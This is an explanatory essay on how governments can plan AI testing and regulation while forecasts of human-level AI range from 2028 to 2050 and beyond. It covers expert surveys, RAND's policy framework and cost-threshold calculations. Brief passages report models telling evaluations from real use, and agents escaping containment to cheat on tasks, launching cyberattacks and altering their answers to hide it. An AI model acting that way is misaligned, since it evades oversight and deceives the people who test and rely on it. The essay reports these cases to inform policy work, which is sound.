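# How governments plan AI assurance and regulation when forecasts of human-level AI disagree

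## AI timelines, AI assurance and why one affects the other

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability. Careful forecasters spread the probability across years, and other people then quote the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system and its developer deserve trust, through tests, audits, certification or inspection. Governments have to consider timelines when planning assurance because checking very capable systems requires trained staff, agreed methods and often new laws. These take years to put in place, and forecasts of when such systems will exist range from next year to the next century.

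Forecasters mostly predict one of two levels of AI ability. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, and think it plausible that such systems will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. Transformative AI has effects on the economy and society comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. A company could have human-level AI in its laboratory well before AI had such effects. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, can be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology while remaining below human level overall.

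Assurance capacity means the people, methods, standards, institutions, access and legal powers that assurance needs. In an April 2026 test, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, work that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. To run such a test, an institute needs people who know both network intrusion and language models, a realistic simulation, human performance to compare against, and access to the model. To act on the result, it needs a standard for how much capability is too much, and legal powers in case the developer disagrees. OpenAI released a version of the model to the general public, relying on safeguards that refuse worrying requests from ordinary users. The institute had measured the model's ability, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of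 government evals* reported the complaint that outsiders did not know whether those safeguards were adequate.

Lead time is the time from the decision to build a capacity until it works. Evaluators need training before they can develop methods, and a standards body can hardly standardize a method that nobody has tried. Third-party assurance, which is done by a body independent of the system's developer and user, also needs a way to decide which bodies are competent.

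The pace of AI progress determines how long a test stays useful, as well as when assurance capacity has to be ready. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by the researchers, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual assessment, needed two updates in the autumn of 2025 because capabilities were advancing too fast for its schedule. Some tests also fail because models recognize them. METR's *Notes*, the working papers of a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of ability, often by noticing that the environment looks fake.

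### The forecasts and what each one counts

For years the standard source for AI timelines was a survey of AI researchers. The latest large one, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts date from the year GPT-4 appeared, but they still circulate as if they were new because the journal article came out only in October 2025.

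The 69-year gap between those two answers has little to do with technology. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be close to doing every job, and a group with one settled view would give similar dates for both. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to framing, and add that changing the wording within a single definition can move the median by ten to fifteen years. Two ministers briefed from the same survey could therefore be given different dates, one 2047 and the other 2116.

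The nearest equivalent for 2026 is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members are AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report on the panel's answers from April and May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

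The panel's 2050 date is the year of even odds only if a condition holds, and that condition has an 80% chance of holding. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40%, and it reaches 50% in roughly 2057, assuming a straight line between the panel's figures.

Forecasting platforms give earlier dates than surveys. Nearly 2,000 users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, have answered its four-condition question on AGI. In February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review that also finds fault with the definition. Platforms have to choose conditions that somebody can check, which narrows the target, and Sarma and colleagues think this alone probably makes platform forecasts earlier.

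Models based on computing power calculate a date for human-level AI, but their parameters still depend on opinion. In her 2020 report Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra used estimates of the human brain's computation to project when AI would have matching computing power available, with a median of about 2050. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them move the result by decades. Analysts who have since put newer trends into such models get central dates around 2030. A much simpler model by Thomas Kwa, which he described in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, has eight parameters and projects 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

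Leaders of AI laboratories give the earliest dates, and they rarely give probabilities for a range of dates. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Laboratory leaders see unreleased systems, which is one reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they also raise and spend enormous sums based on the same beliefs, so their investment does not independently confirm their forecasts. They also disagree with each other. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly far longer.

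| Who and when | What has to exist | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | As for the expert panel | 2047, if before 2100 |
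| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AGI under four checkable conditions | 2033 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | Automation of 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | As for Kokotajlo | Mid-2030 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Nobel-laureate level in several fields | 2027 to early 2028 |

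### How the forecasts have moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are members of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Many readers took the title as a prediction. In January 2026 the group objected that it had never been confident of that year, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. By then the group had a new model and later dates. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

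In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasts moved earlier again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. One of Kokotajlo's reasons was faster growth in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human professional needs, that an AI agent completes with a given rate of success. He had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every four. His other reason was more subjective. He had assumed that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but he lowered the requirement to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

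In August 2026 the group brought its dates slightly closer still and changed its preferred method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If uplift minus one grows exponentially, the wait is

months = D × log₂[(U′ − 1) / (U − 1)]

where U is uplift today, U′ the uplift of an automated coder, and D the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians are U = 2, U′ = 20 and D = 5, which gives 21 months, or the spring of 2028. But nobody knows U. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey, and with a doubling time of 3.5 months the wait shrinks to nine months. Take instead the 1.04 that Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound, keep his doubling time, and it grows to 44 months. One short formula thus covers everything from spring 2027 to spring 2030, depending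 on how far one trusts programmers' reports of their own speed.

The group also clarified in August that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A government that plans to intervene therefore cannot use those dates without adjusting them.

Other forecasts have mostly moved earlier as well. The researchers' median date for machines better than humans at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Metaculus users' forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033, although 80,000 Hours found that it had moved two years later over the twelve months to February 2026. Near-term forecasts can become outdated within weeks. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published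 a figure of 3.1 hours.

### Whether current methods suffice

Better definitions would remove some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They trace this to three disputes, the largest of which is whether today's methods will lead to human-level AI with more computing power and data, or whether new methods are needed.

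People who think scaling is enough to reach human-level AI point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as computing power and data grow. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and there is no principled reason why they should fail at any particular size. Sceptics answer that current systems lack an internal model of the world and reason poorly about causes, and that training will use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. The strongest sceptics add that current systems lack the originality to invent their own successors.

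On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, across a huge body of writing. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

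METR's analysts fitted two straight lines to these data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. The loss would take between five and six months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

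The steep line is based on only the few models OpenAI has trained this year and a small sample of the company's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is a measurement artefact. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the rate will drop back once those delayed gains run out. Nothing published so far rules out this explanation.

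Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning after pretraining (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) makes the same point by comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4, which is almost three years older but had pretraining that was nearly as good. The reverse may be happening now, since the trend in broad capability indices has not bent the way the trend in loss has. To explain this gap, METR's researchers offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

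*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) draws a modest conclusion from OpenAI's figures, that pre-training still brings improvements, and this seems safe. It doesn't settle whether pre-training is enough for human-level AI, because both camps expected the curves to keep improving. Sarma and colleagues would therefore look for success on problems unlike anything in the training data. Mathematics is the best place to look so far. In 2025, a quarter of the expert panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. By November 2026, an OpenAI model had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. That does not show that AI can do most jobs, but it is strong evidence against the claim that current methods can only recombine what people already know.

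### How fast AI spreads through the economy

An AI system may be able to do a job long before anyone uses it for that job. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. Economists who expect slow change from AI cite regulation, liability, reorganisation and public resistance. Their opponents reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that a sufficiently capable system could help overcome the obstacles to its own adoption.

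Benchmarks overstate how well AI does real software work. One of Anthropic's models scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), considers a reliable proxy for coding competence. But METR found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those AI completes inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 110.

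Performance is nonetheless improving. Import AI reported that the highest success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, a roughly sixfold increase in nine months. AI systems are still a long way from replacing freelancers.

The two parts of this dispute, how fast AI capabilities advance and how fast people adopt them, affect assurance differently. The work of auditing AI in hospitals and banks will grow only as fast as those institutions adopt it, but a model that can break into networks needs testing as soon as it exists, however few people use it.

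### How fast AI speeds up its own development

The remaining dispute is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Some expect AI to speed up research slightly at first and dramatically later, with visible effects at each step and years to respond. Others think a feedback loop inside one laboratory could compress years of progress into months or weeks before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back, perhaps for a decade or more after AI has fully automated the research.

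In July 2026, researchers tested whether AI could do AI research on its own by giving AI agents research tasks and having experts review the results. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research process. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in the same ways with different supporting software. The researchers call their evidence early, and newer models have come out since, but it suggests that AI could not yet do AI research on its own in the summer of 2026.

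Progress has sped up nonetheless. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found faster progress on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. The new technique can explain that acceleration without a feedback loop. More recent evidence gives some support to a loop. METR thinks AI probably drove much of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, though it lacks decisive evidence, as EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Pachocki considers it conceivable that many fundamental advances in pretraining will arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027. The evidence from 2026 indicates that AI makes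 AI researchers considerably faster but does not yet replace them. Nobody outside the laboratories can currently tell whether this is an early stage of the loop or a plateau below it, because the companies hold the best data (internal productivity figures, records of who or what wrote the code).

### Committing before the forecasts agree

Planners call uncertainty "deep" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of an outcome or on the model for estimating them. AI timelines fit this description, and waiting is unlikely to help much. The evidence that would settle whether current methods can produce human-level AI will come from training runs costing ten billion dollars or more. The dispute about economic change may continue until employers and regulators have to deal with systems far more capable than today's. The clearest sign of self-improvement would be AI doing most of the research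 at a leading laboratory, but by then the acceleration would already be under way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

A government that waits for forecasters to agree would therefore be waiting for much the same systems it wants to be able to check. It has to decide whether to hire evaluators, commission standards and ask for legal powers while serious forecasters still give dates as far apart as 2028 and 2050. If it starts now and the systems don't arrive until 2050, it will have paid for some tests that it must replace several times, but if it waits and they arrive in 2028, nobody will be ready to examine them.

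## RAND's framework for separating date-dependent measures from the rest

In the chapter of their RAND review on decisions, Sarma and colleagues propose sorting policies by how much each one depends on when advanced AI arrives. A government can then start on some of them without first deciding which forecaster to believe. Sarma and colleagues don't accept as it stands the usual argument for committing early, which is that preparing too little for advanced AI would be worse than preparing too much.

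### Whether preparing too little costs more

The cost of over-preparing for transformative AI looks small when two scenarios are compared. In the first, it arrives in the early 2030s and governments have done little. Companies might release systems with dangerous abilities and no safeguards, regulators would improvise, and countries with a more coherent plan would gain an advantage. In the second, governments prepare in the 2020s and transformative AI does not arrive until 2050. They have paid early for evaluation facilities, technical staff and monitoring, but they can use all of these in the meantime.

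Sarma and colleagues answer that the comparison leaves out most of the downsides of caution. Money and staff committed to speculative scenarios are not available for present problems. Badly designed rules can hamper open-source development and the use of AI for defence, and they impose compliance costs that large companies can afford but start-ups can't. Officials tend to underweight these downsides because they arrive late and are spread thinly across many people, whereas everyone notices a disaster and can say who failed to prevent it. The argument also sets no limit on safety spending, because a large enough catastrophe will justify almost any increase.

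One of these costs, they say, can't be measured, because nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. Economists have tried to measure such losses in other industries. Gans (2024), in a paper on the best rate of AI adoption when harms are uncertain, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. That is a large response to a rule that was only a possibility, though fewer patents need not mean fewer useful devices.

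The asymmetry holds for some measures but is doubtful for others. A team of evaluators costs little and obstructs no one, while a licensing regime can do harm from the day it starts if the danger is still 25 years away.

### Measures that depend on a date and measures that do not

A no-regret measure is worth taking whichever timeline proves right. Sarma and colleagues call such measures robust across scenarios. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination. These institutional capacities don't depend on a particular technology, so they should remain useful even if human-level AI comes from methods quite unlike today's.

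A timeline-contingent measure is worthwhile only if human-level AI arrives within a certain period. The review's examples are aggressive near-term safety requirements, which depend on short timelines, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce, which depends on long ones. Officials rarely think of inaction as a bet on timelines, but a ministry that postpones a decision until it knows more is in effect assuming that human-level AI will arrive late. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state such assumptions openly and revisit them.

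RAND also advises governments to time different policies by different kinds of evidence. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capability and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it, so evaluators need access before release. Innovation policy should ignore timelines, because research programmes, training and computing infrastructure take years to produce results and are expensive to stop and restart. Labour policy can wait for measurable effects, such as job losses and wage changes.

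The labour advice has a large exception. Extra unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers can carry between jobs take years to legislate and set up, so a government has to build the systems for delivering them before it has the evidence to decide whether to spend the money. The same applies to AI assurance. Officials can wait to see what a model does before deciding whether to restrict it, provided that somebody has already built a way to find out.

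Sarma and colleagues repeat the asymmetry argument in their advice on security. They justify planning for the shorter timelines by saying that being caught unprepared is substantially worse than building evaluation facilities too early. They give no figures for this, and it would help to know what figures the argument requires.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can start building some assurance capacity in January 2027, and the work takes four years. A planner with short timelines estimates a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives before the capacity is ready, while a planner with long timelines estimates 10%. If the government waits two years to start, their estimates rise to 65% and 15%.

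Waiting saves a sum S, and it raises the probability of being unprepared from p₀ to p₁. If being unprepared would cost L, starting now pays when

L × (p₁ − p₀) > S, or L > S / (p₁ − p₀)

| | Short-timeline planner | Long-timeline planner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being unprepared, starting in 2027 | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of being unprepared, starting in 2029 | 65% | 15% |
| Loss above which starting now pays, if waiting saves £400 million | £2.7 billion | £8 billion |
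| Loss above which starting now pays, if waiting saves £10 billion | £67 billion | £200 billion |

The £400 million might be the price of a testing body, and the £10 billion the price of a mandate that binds a whole industry. To justify either one, the long-timeline planner needs a loss three times as large as the short-timeline planner does. The testing body's lower price doesn't change either planner's view of the odds, but it puts both thresholds below the losses that most people worried about AI have in mind. The long-timeline planner's threshold for the testing body is £8 billion, about 0.3% of what the British economy produces in a year, and a serious cyberattack on infrastructure could plausibly cost that much. That planner's threshold for the mandate is £200 billion, or nearly 7%. For any loss between £67 billion and £200 billion, the planners would agree to fund the testing body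 and disagree about the mandate, so disagreement over timelines is less of an obstacle to low-cost capacity than to costly rules.

The formula depends on how much the probability rises over the two years of delay, not on its overall level, so people who expect AI very soon can have less reason to start immediately than those who expect it later. Suppose a third planner puts the chance of arrival at 95% before 2031 and 97% before 2033. Waiting adds only two percentage points of risk, so the loss would have to reach £20 billion to justify starting even the £400 million capacity immediately, a higher threshold than the long-timeline planner's. Someone this sure of an early date should favour measures that a government can finish within a year. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view without the arithmetic. They argue that many of the preparations they recommend would not mature in time on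 the shortest credible timelines, so governments should prioritise what they can do quickly.

The calculation leaves out a good deal, including some factors that favour waiting. It assumes that working capacity prevents the entire loss. If tests and legal powers would prevent only a tenth of it, every threshold rises tenfold, and for the short-timeline planner even the testing body is justified only if the loss would be at least £27 billion. The calculation also leaves out anything the government might learn in the two years, such as which tests predict real behaviour, and the cost of replacing methods that go out of date.

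Other omissions favour starting now. A half-built testing body can already examine the models on sale, and its staff learn from doing so. The calculation assumes a fixed lead time of four years, but a government could pay to speed up the work somewhat, and would find this easier with a team in place. The calculation, whose probabilities are all guesses, also treats arrival as a single event with a single cost, although dangerous abilities are likely to appear one at a time.

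### Planning across the whole range of dates

The two planners disagree because their forecasts differ. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that neither should have much confidence in their forecast. Well-informed people disagree so widely that anyone who gives a narrow range must believe they can predict better than equally capable colleagues. Many experts known for early or late dates spread their own probabilities over decades. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

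Ord warns ministers against two responses to a range this wide. One is to pick whichever date suits them, on the grounds that experts find it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because no eruption is also a credible outcome. The other is to wait for the forecasts to converge, which would leave ministers with only the bluntest measures.

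He recommends a portfolio that leans towards early arrival by more than the probabilities alone warrant, because the world is least prepared for AI that comes soon. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too much of it, though he admits he can't see everything they are working on.

Ord's argument discounts long projects less than one might expect. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. He also discounts long projects because work on AI safety is scarcer now than it will be later, which makes quick contributions more valuable. Even so, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off,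 it remains the best about half the time. His examples include founding research fields and training people, which are both a large part of assurance capacity. Ord's odds would place him between the two invented planners, closer to the one with long timelines, and he would still start long projects.

Ord adds that if human-level AI arrives late, it will arrive in a different world. By 2035 other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. The later it arrives, the less useful plans tailored to today's circumstances will be. For assurance, this favours trained people and general powers to obtain information over rules written around today's few leading companies.

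A finance ministry cannot work out how much to spend from his advice, because "more than the probabilities warrant" gives a direction but no amount. Two officials who both accept a broad distribution could still propose budgets that differ by a factor of ten.

### Whether no-regret measures are enough

In *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark of Anthropic listed the no-regret measures he had recommended for years: independent organisations to measure and evaluate AI, better monitoring of the economy, more chip factories and power stations, and stronger security at the leading developers. All of these would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But Clark wrote that they would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if it came at the end of 2026 or in 2027.

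If AI came late, a government would regret the measures he thought might suffice. Security strict enough to stop spies and disloyal staff would make laboratories miserable places to work, and the laboratories might abandon it after a few uneventful years. Compulsory third-party testing before release would make every launch harder and could provoke a backlash. He saw a preview of that backlash in the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Dramatic public warnings about misuse could lead people to ignore later warnings if nothing happened, and might give someone the idea of misusing AI.

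Clark works for a company that would be subject to compulsory testing, which is a reason for some care with his estimate of its cost. Security and third-party testing appear on both of his lists. He classes modest investment in laboratory security and an industry of independent evaluators as no-regret, but not extreme security or a law requiring companies to use those evaluators. Whether a measure is date-dependent therefore depends partly on how far a government takes it, which sorting policies by name will miss.

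Some measures on the lists also have to come before others. A law that requires third-party testing is useless until competent third parties exist, and they take years to train. Funding evaluators now lets a government pass the law later. Without them, it loses that option for several years, whatever it comes to believe about timelines. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), bases its whole strategy on this. Its premises are that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that what such systems will do is deeply uncertain, and that governments will probably have to oversee them to some degree. It concludes that governments should build the capacity to respond to many scenarios.

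This partly answers Clark, but an option is valuable only if the government uses it in time. If dangerous systems arrive in 2027, evaluators hired in 2026 will still be learning the job, and parliament will not yet have debated the law.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject Ord and Clark's shared premise that advanced AI may bring abrupt change that governments should hedge against. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform society slowly, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. They also expect the disagreement to last and ask what policymakers should do in the meantime.

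They doubt that compromise between the camps can work. Someone who fears a superintelligence wants few organisations to have powerful AI, so that governments can watch them. Someone who fears terrorists, monopolies and authoritarian governments wants power spread out, which often means making good models widely available. A policy halfway between the two might protect against neither danger.

They also object to calculations like the one above. A sound probability comes from a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that vary by orders of magnitude. They also don't think cost-benefit analysis can quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom for reasons many of them reasonably reject.

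The criticism is fair, but a government can avoid most of it by calculating how much delay would have to raise the chance of a loss to justify acting early. For a possible loss of £100 billion, capacity that costs £400 million to start early is worth it if delay would raise the chance of that loss by at least 0.4 percentage points. For the £10 billion mandate, the threshold is 10 points. An official can judge that the first threshold is low and the second high without a well-founded probability. The objection about freedom remains, and it applies far more to the mandate than to the testing body.

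Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning action taken before harm occurs that leaves society better able to limit the damage. They sort the measures into four groups and call three of them no-regret: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical and institutional capacity, and adopting direct defences such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The fourth group includes open model releases and competition between regulators. These would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, and Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them cautiously, ready to change course.

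In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the question in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects will be gradual, but argues that its abilities emerge unexpectedly even for its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They say nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly, and worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck. If rivals match the best models within months, they say, restriction gains only those months, which governments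 should use to strengthen hospitals, power grids and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

They object less to testing than to a state that decides which models anyone may publish. They place voluntary evaluation before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures, and they think it could help by giving defenders time to prepare. They also include transparency requirements for developers on their list of no-regret measures.

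*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author suspects that their policies may be right for the opposite reason, that AI is abnormal and slowing down one's own defences would therefore be especially dangerous. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their case against pre-emptive restriction does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

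Resilience also takes a long time to build, because it depends on thousands of schools, hospitals and small agencies that have no security staff. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, that the American federal government is bad at all of these, and that it has taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support. If human-level AI arrives early, a defence that requires better government everywhere may be the least likely to be ready.

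### Acting before the evidence arrives

Neither camp can currently prove its case, but policymakers still have to decide whether to act or wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the report and Kapoor belonged to its writing group, so this description does not come from only one camp.

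The dilemma has two main causes. The first is that developers can't reliably predict what a model will do, and tests before release often miss what happens afterwards. In one study, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores barely changed, so an evaluator who relied on benchmarks would have passed them. The second cause is that developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves, including details of their training data and internal tests. Competition between companies makes the dilemma worse, and so do slow institutions, since a major law takes years while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

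Rules can go out of date even when lawmakers act early. Several governments set obligations according to the computing power used to train a model. Developers then found they could improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold based on training does not capture.

Some politicians have treated missing evidence as a reason not to legislate. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises the demand that risks be observed before anyone regulates them. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel similarly warned in July 2026 that governments that wait for clear proof may get it too late to use it.

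Evidence does sometimes emerge, though often through an accident. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, described AI agents that had broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to conceal it. Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, told the council to act now.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce some since January 2025, including safety evaluations, published safety protocols, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It is too soon to know how useful these will be, but with them in place, a government that delays a costly mandate by two years may get the facts it needs to decide on it, when it might otherwise learn little.

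### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how long it makes sense to wait and learn. In the model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

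Let μ be society's current belief that there will be a disaster and λ the rate at which it would strike if there is one. The chance that a sector is stuck is η. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The factor α converts the new technology's quality into output, and δ does the same for its damage after a disaster. A sector should switch when

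αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss: the chance that disaster strikes now and traps the sector, multiplied by the value of the old output it would forgo and the net damage it would suffer from then on. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so switching becomes worthwhile for more sectors. The best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

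Faster improvement in the new technology can make slower adoption optimal. The damage grows with the technology's power, and faster growth raises the damage's present value. With a discount rate of 4%, damage that grows at 2.6% a year has a present value about 71 times its current annual level, and at 3.8% the multiple is 500. A short delay also matters less when the future benefits are so large. The result holds only if the damage exceeds the new technology's output; if it is smaller, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption.

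In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that any disaster would take 20 years to appear on average, that half the sectors would be stuck, and that damage would be between one and five times output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher. It takes this long because the estimated chance of a coming disaster falls slowly, from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40.

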